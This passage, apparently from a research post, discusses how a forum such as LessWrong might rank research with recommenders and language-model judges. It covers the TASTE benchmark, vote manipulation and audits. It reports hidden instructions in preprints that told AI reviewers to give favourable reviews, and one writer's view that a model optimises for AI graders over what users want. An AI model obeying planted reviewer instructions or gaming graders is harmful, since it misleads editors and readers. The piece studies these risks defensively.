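Requiring invitations barely inconveniences established members but is a serious obstacle for outsiders. The requirement also protects less than it used to, because members usually invite people whose writing impresses them, and the Zurich accounts were good at impressing strangers. A video call before each invitation would help, but it would also exclude people who need to stay anonymous.

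A refundable deposit would be fairer than a fee. Suppose new voters pay $50 and get it back after six months if they follow the rules. At 4% interest, this costs an honest user about $1, although some people can't spare the $50. Someone with ten accounts would have to deposit $500. If moderators have a one in five chance of catching the whole group, the attacker would lose $100 on average. The forum would need a careful appeals process, since a mistaken ban would take someone's money.

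Moltbook tried puzzles, which burden honest users less than any of these. From 25 February, agents had to solve a maths problem before a new post became publicly visible. Spammers' agents can solve such puzzles as easily as honest agents can. The share of posts flagged as spam then rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook also loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time, so the puzzles probably didn't cause the increase, but they didn't prevent it.

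LessWrong could reduce the burden by asking for proof of personhood only from people who want their votes to count for more than 1 point. The ten accounts from the opening example would then add 10 points to a post instead of 30, unless their owner found nine other people to verify them. Established members who refused the check would lose much more, since a strong vote worth 10 points would fall to 1. The forum might therefore exempt accounts that earned most of their karma before language models could write convincing comments.

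## Language models as judges and curators of research

A forum worried about false votes could let software choose more of its posts. A recommender could learn from clicks and votes which posts to show each reader, or a language model could act as a judge, reading and scoring papers. Editors could also keep choosing, with a language model helping them read and check papers. A recommender tends to copy its readers' habits. A model judge makes its own mistakes, which editors may adopt if they see its score before judging a paper themselves.

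### How LessWrong's feed drifted towards clickbait

LessWrong built its recommender on an outside service called Recombee, so the team didn't know exactly which algorithms it used. The early versions got extra clicks by serving clickbait and favoured posts such as *If you weren't such an idiot...*, according to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*. The team member who worked on the algorithm called it "good at the stated objective but not my actual objective".

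Two changes fixed most of the problem. The feed had been showing the same few posts from the top of its list, so the team made it rotate its picks. The team also required 50% of picks to come from posts more than a year old, 30% from posts between 30 days and a year old, and 20% from newer ones. These age quotas lowered the click rate, but the team thought they were clearly worth it. The team member then rated the quality of the picks at 7 out of 10 and their fit to individual readers at 6 out of 10.

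The age limits don't measure quality, so an old clickbait post can meet them as easily as a careful one. They probably help by making the feed draw on a much larger and more varied set of posts, but they also limit new research to one or two of the recommender's picks in a 15-row list. The team still checked the picks by hand, because it couldn't tell from clicks or votes whether the feed was showing people good posts.

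### What a recommender learns from votes

LessWrong's recommender counts a post as read when someone scrolls down to the comments. Votes are rare, and they didn't stop the early feed from favoring clickbait, though they might seem a better guide to quality than clicks or reading.

More votes wouldn't remove this bias. Suppose the average vote on a post is

*v* = *q* + *bc* + *e*,

where *q* is the quality of the research, *c* is how provocative the post is, *b* is how much voters reward provocation, and *e* is random noise. A recommender that predicts votes as accurately as possible will predict *q* + *bc*. Extra data averages out the noise but leaves *bc* in place. With *b* = 2, a post with *q* = 3 and *c* = 2 gets a predicted score of 7 and beats a calmer post with *q* = 5 and *c* = 0.

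Personal recommendations could reduce karma's bias toward posts with wide appeal over specialist ones. A paper with eight upvotes, all from interpretability researchers, would rank low on a shared front page. A recommender could show it to other people who read about interpretability, if there were enough votes and clicks to link the paper to those readers.

Attackers can fake such connections. Many recommenders look for posts that the same people like, and a common measure of the similarity between posts A and B is

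*n*(A and B) / √(*n*(A) × *n*(B)),

where each *n* counts the people who upvoted the post or posts in brackets. If 40 people upvoted A, 8 upvoted B and 2 upvoted both, the similarity is 2 / √320, or about 0.11. Ten fake accounts that upvote both posts raise it to 12 / √900, or 0.40. A system using this measure would start recommending B to A's readers, although only two real people had liked both.

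Time decay eventually pushes a post with ten false upvotes off an ordinary front page, but a false connection in a recommender lasts until someone deletes the votes and updates the system. Old posts are especially vulnerable to this manipulation because they make up 80% of LessWrong's recommendations and few honest readers still vote on them. Clicks may be even easier to manipulate than votes, since a site that counts every click equally loses the protection of weighted voting.

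The recommender also affects its own future data. Posts that it shows often have more chances to collect clicks and votes, and it gets no data on posts that it never shows, so an early mistake can look correct later.

### The TASTE benchmark

A language model that reads the research needn't copy voters' mistakes, but it has to be able to tell good work from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

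Four researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues chose 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, made the same choice 60% of the time. Researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer agreed with that answer about 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two scored near chance and one scored below it.

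Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of those 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, where guessing would have got 9. Models probably did worse on these pairs because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, which the instructions had told both people and models not to focus on. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs, but that is only about three pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

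Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability that one was better, by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both orders, which a forum could also do by running each comparison twice. Giving Fable 5 more time to reason raised its agreement from 48% to 60%, but the other models didn't improve consistently with more reasoning.

### How far the experts agreed

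The 77% figure comes from pairs that the researchers had selected for clear differences. Before this selection, the researchers often disagreed. The table shows how often researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with a preference between two proposals written for the same question.

| Confidence of the researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
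| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement among the researchers overall. It seemed to help only those who were strongly confident afterwards, and the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. The models judged the proposals without discussion, but the test compares them with researchers who had talked to a colleague and kept only their clearest judgements.

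For a typical pair of these proposals, then, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match. The disagreement may partly reflect the test conditions, since experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a language model had already filtered out the weakest ones. A forum receives a much wider range of work, including posts that almost any competent reader would reject. The filtering may also have made the test unusually hard for models, because it removed the proposals that a model could most easily recognise as bad.

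Disagreement among experts makes a model look worse than it is, if we assume that every pair has a right answer and that people make independent mistakes. Two experts who are each right with probability *a* agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Setting this to 0.77 gives *a* ≈ 0.87. A model that agrees with such an expert 60% of the time would then be right about 64% of the time, because some of its disagreements are the expert's mistakes. But the assumption is doubtful here. Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. They attributed another 21% to how researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality, and these disagreements may not involve a mistake.

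Models do much better on questions that an experiment can answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% CI 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. But TasteVal doesn't test whether models can decide which problems are worth solving, as a curator must. Its models could also improve their experiments after seeing results, while a model ranking new papers gets no such feedback.

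Citations could provide feedback on published papers. *TastyBench* (2025) ranked papers by how quickly they gained citations and tested whether models could predict the ranking. The models did poorly, but citations may be a poor measure of what the test was meant to measure. Citations accumulate slowly, and alignment posts that never become formal papers may receive few even if researchers use their ideas.

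Experts' opinions of a proposal also don't reliably predict how the work will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either a person or a language model. After the ideas were carried out, blind reviewers' ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. A judge with perfect agreement on TASTE could therefore still favour proposals that seem promising but work less well in practice.

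### AI reviewers and finished papers

A model has more evidence for judging a finished paper than a proposal, because the paper contains results. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) compared a model's reviews with the acceptance decisions of a machine learning conference. Averaged across accepted and rejected papers, the model's accuracy was 65%, about the same as human reviewers' 66%. However, the papers dated from 2022, so the model might have seen them or discussions of them in training. A model can also raise its score by repeating mistakes that reviewers share.

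A model judge may also favour AI-written text. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, film or academic paper, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the AI-written version more often than human judges did. If a forum ranked papers this way, researchers would have an incentive to let a model rewrite their summaries. On LessWrong, this incentive would conflict with moderation, because moderators reject many new posts for containing AI-written text.

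Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers directly. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review, hidden from human readers, in 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. One researcher defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI when they weren't supposed to. That might explain hiding an instruction, but it doesn't explain why the instruction was to give a favourable review.

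Hidden instructions can work because a language model receives the forum's request and the paper as one stream of text, and may follow commands in either. A forum could give the model an image of the page instead of the underlying file, so that the model receives only what a reader can see. The forum could also flag any text that appears in the file but not on the page. Neither step would address visible wording that makes a weak result sound important, which also misleads human reviewers.

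### When everyone uses the same judge

Suppose a weak paper has a 20% chance of fooling any one judge. If five judges make independent mistakes, the chance that at least three approve it is

10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Five copies of the same model with the same instructions would make nearly the same mistakes, so the chance would stay close to 20%, even if the copies belonged to different organisations. If LessWrong, a research funder and a conference all used one model, an unusual paper that the model undervalued would do badly at all three. At present, transparency researchers whom the Alignment Forum overlooks can still publish in computer science venues, whose reviewers overlook different things.

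Authors also have more to gain from studying a judge that is widely used. An author with access to the same model can privately test a hundred versions of a paper and submit the one that scores best. Suppose the versions are equally good, but differences in wording shift their scores randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a five-point scale. The highest-scoring of the 100 will be about 1.25 points above the average, enough to turn a 3 into a 4.25. A moderator would find no suspicious accounts or votes, and an honest author who uses AI to polish a paper might do something similar.

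Language models may become very good at this kind of rewriting. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that OpenAI's newest Astra model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when this wasn't what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression rather than a measurement, but the same model scored below chance on TASTE. A forum should worry about authors using a model that is better at getting high ratings from an AI judge than at recognising what experts value.

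Keeping the judge's instructions secret would make rehearsal less accurate, but wouldn't prevent it. Versions of a paper that do well under several plausible sets of instructions would probably do well under the real set. Secrecy would also make it harder for honest authors to understand why a paper ranked low.

### Help for human judges

A language model can help reviewers without judging which paper is better. At the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, organisers used one to give reviewers private feedback on problems such as vague criticism in about 20,000 randomly selected reviews. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and they still scored the papers themselves.

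The disagreements in TASTE suggest where such help would be most useful. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In these cases, about a third of the total, a model could quote the passage that a reviewer seems to have missed or list related papers, and the reviewer could check either quickly. For the 44% that came from different expectations or priorities, a model would mostly add another opinion.

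Reviewers should record their own score before they see the model's. An AI score stated with confidence may sway them much as a false early upvote sways later voters. If they all start from the model's answer, ten reviewers may supply little more independent judgement than one. This takes no extra time, and it lets the forum measure how often reviewers change their scores after seeing the model's, and in which direction.

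Editors also have to read some papers that the model ranks low. If the model cuts 100 submissions to 10 and an editor reads only those, the model alone has rejected the other 90. An editor who chooses well among the ten might still never notice that the model ranked the best paper 43rd.

### Random exposure and several judges

Random exposure gives every new post some readers before it is ranked. Suppose LessWrong showed each post to 200 randomly chosen readers. At about 25 posts a day, this would take 5,000 views a day, or roughly 8% of the site's average daily page views in 2025. If 5% of readers would upvote one post and 10% would upvote another, the posts would get about 10 and 20 upvotes, each give or take 3 or 4, so the second would usually get more upvotes.

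Showing each post to 200 random readers would give the recommender data on posts that it would otherwise never show. It would also reduce the influence of early voters and attackers. If 1% of active accounts were fake, only about two of the 200 readers would be fake. But random readers can still prefer clickbait, and most can't assess a specialist paper. A forum could draw half of the sample from people who regularly read about the topic, but an attacker could then prepare fake accounts by having them read about it too.

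Using several judges reduces the mistakes they don't share. In the rewriting example, averaging four judges with independent errors would halve the gain from choosing the best of 100 versions, from 1.25 points to about 0.63. But the errors of models from different companies may not be very independent, because the models learn from much of the same text. A specialist, a model and a sample of ordinary readers would probably share fewer mistakes than three language models would.

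When the judges disagree, the forum could average their scores, but this favours papers that nobody dislikes, which is also a drawback of bridging. It could instead let each judge fill a few places on the front page alone. If three independent judges each have a 60% chance of missing an unusual but good paper, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6³, or about 22%. Letting judges pick alone also lets through more weak papers. If each judge has a 10% chance of wrongly picking a particular weak paper, the chance that at least one picks it is about 27%.

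That is often a good tradeoff for a research forum, because readers can skip a weak paper in a minute, but a good paper that nobody sees may have no effect. This changes if a place on the page also brings funding, or if weak papers become so common that readers stop looking.

### Published reasons and later audits

If a model explains that it ranked a paper low because the paper "has no baseline comparison", the author can point to the comparison on page 6. The author couldn't correct this mistake from a score alone. Explanations also help the people running the system. Baig and colleagues read the explanations that models gave in TASTE and found that the question seemed to drive 42% of choices between proposals that answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. In another test, models that had seen examples of the researchers' preferences often relied on crude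 rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A sensible explanation for a paper's score doesn't prove that the language model used that reasoning to reach it. A forum can check by changing the feature that the explanation mentions and having the model score the paper again. Suppose the explanation mentions a missing comparison. If adding the comparison leaves the score the same, while a smoother introduction raises it, the explanation was misleading. Authors can also use published explanations to decide what to put in their next paper, which helps if it leads them to add proper comparisons but does harm if the model mainly rewards confident wording.

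An audit tests whether experts later agree with a curator's choices. The forum would record every score and, at least a year later, ask experts to judge a random sample of papers without seeing how the system had ranked them. The sample would have to include papers the system rejected.

Suppose a model features 100 of 1,000 papers, and experts later judge 50 of the featured papers and 50 of the rejected ones. They consider 20 of the featured papers valuable, but only 2 of the rejected ones. The model probably missed almost as many valuable papers as it found, even though the experts valued 40% of the featured papers they judged and only 4% of the rejected ones. At those rates, there would be about 40 valuable papers among the 100 featured and 36 among the 900 rejected.

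The estimate is also very rough. With 2 valuable papers in a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the number of valuable papers missed is about 4 to 123. Experts should therefore spend most of their time on rejected papers. The forum could sample more heavily from the rejected papers on which the model and specialist readers disagreed, then adjust the estimate to account for this.

The experts' judgments need safeguards as well. TASTE's results suggest asking experts how confident they are, letting them discuss difficult cases and assigning them papers within their own narrow fields. The LessWrong Review already collects later verdicts, but its voters can see karma. If two experts each spent half an hour per paper on 200 papers, an audit would take 200 hours. That is a lot for volunteers, but a forum could more easily pay for one such audit a year than for experts to review everything.

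Audits find mistakes too late to help the people who wrote the audited papers, and a model may have been replaced several times before the first verdict arrives. The forum can deal with the second problem by keeping the audited papers and testing each new model on them before giving it any influence. It would have to withhold the verdicts from the companies that train the models, because a model that had learned the answers would pass the test without being a better judge.
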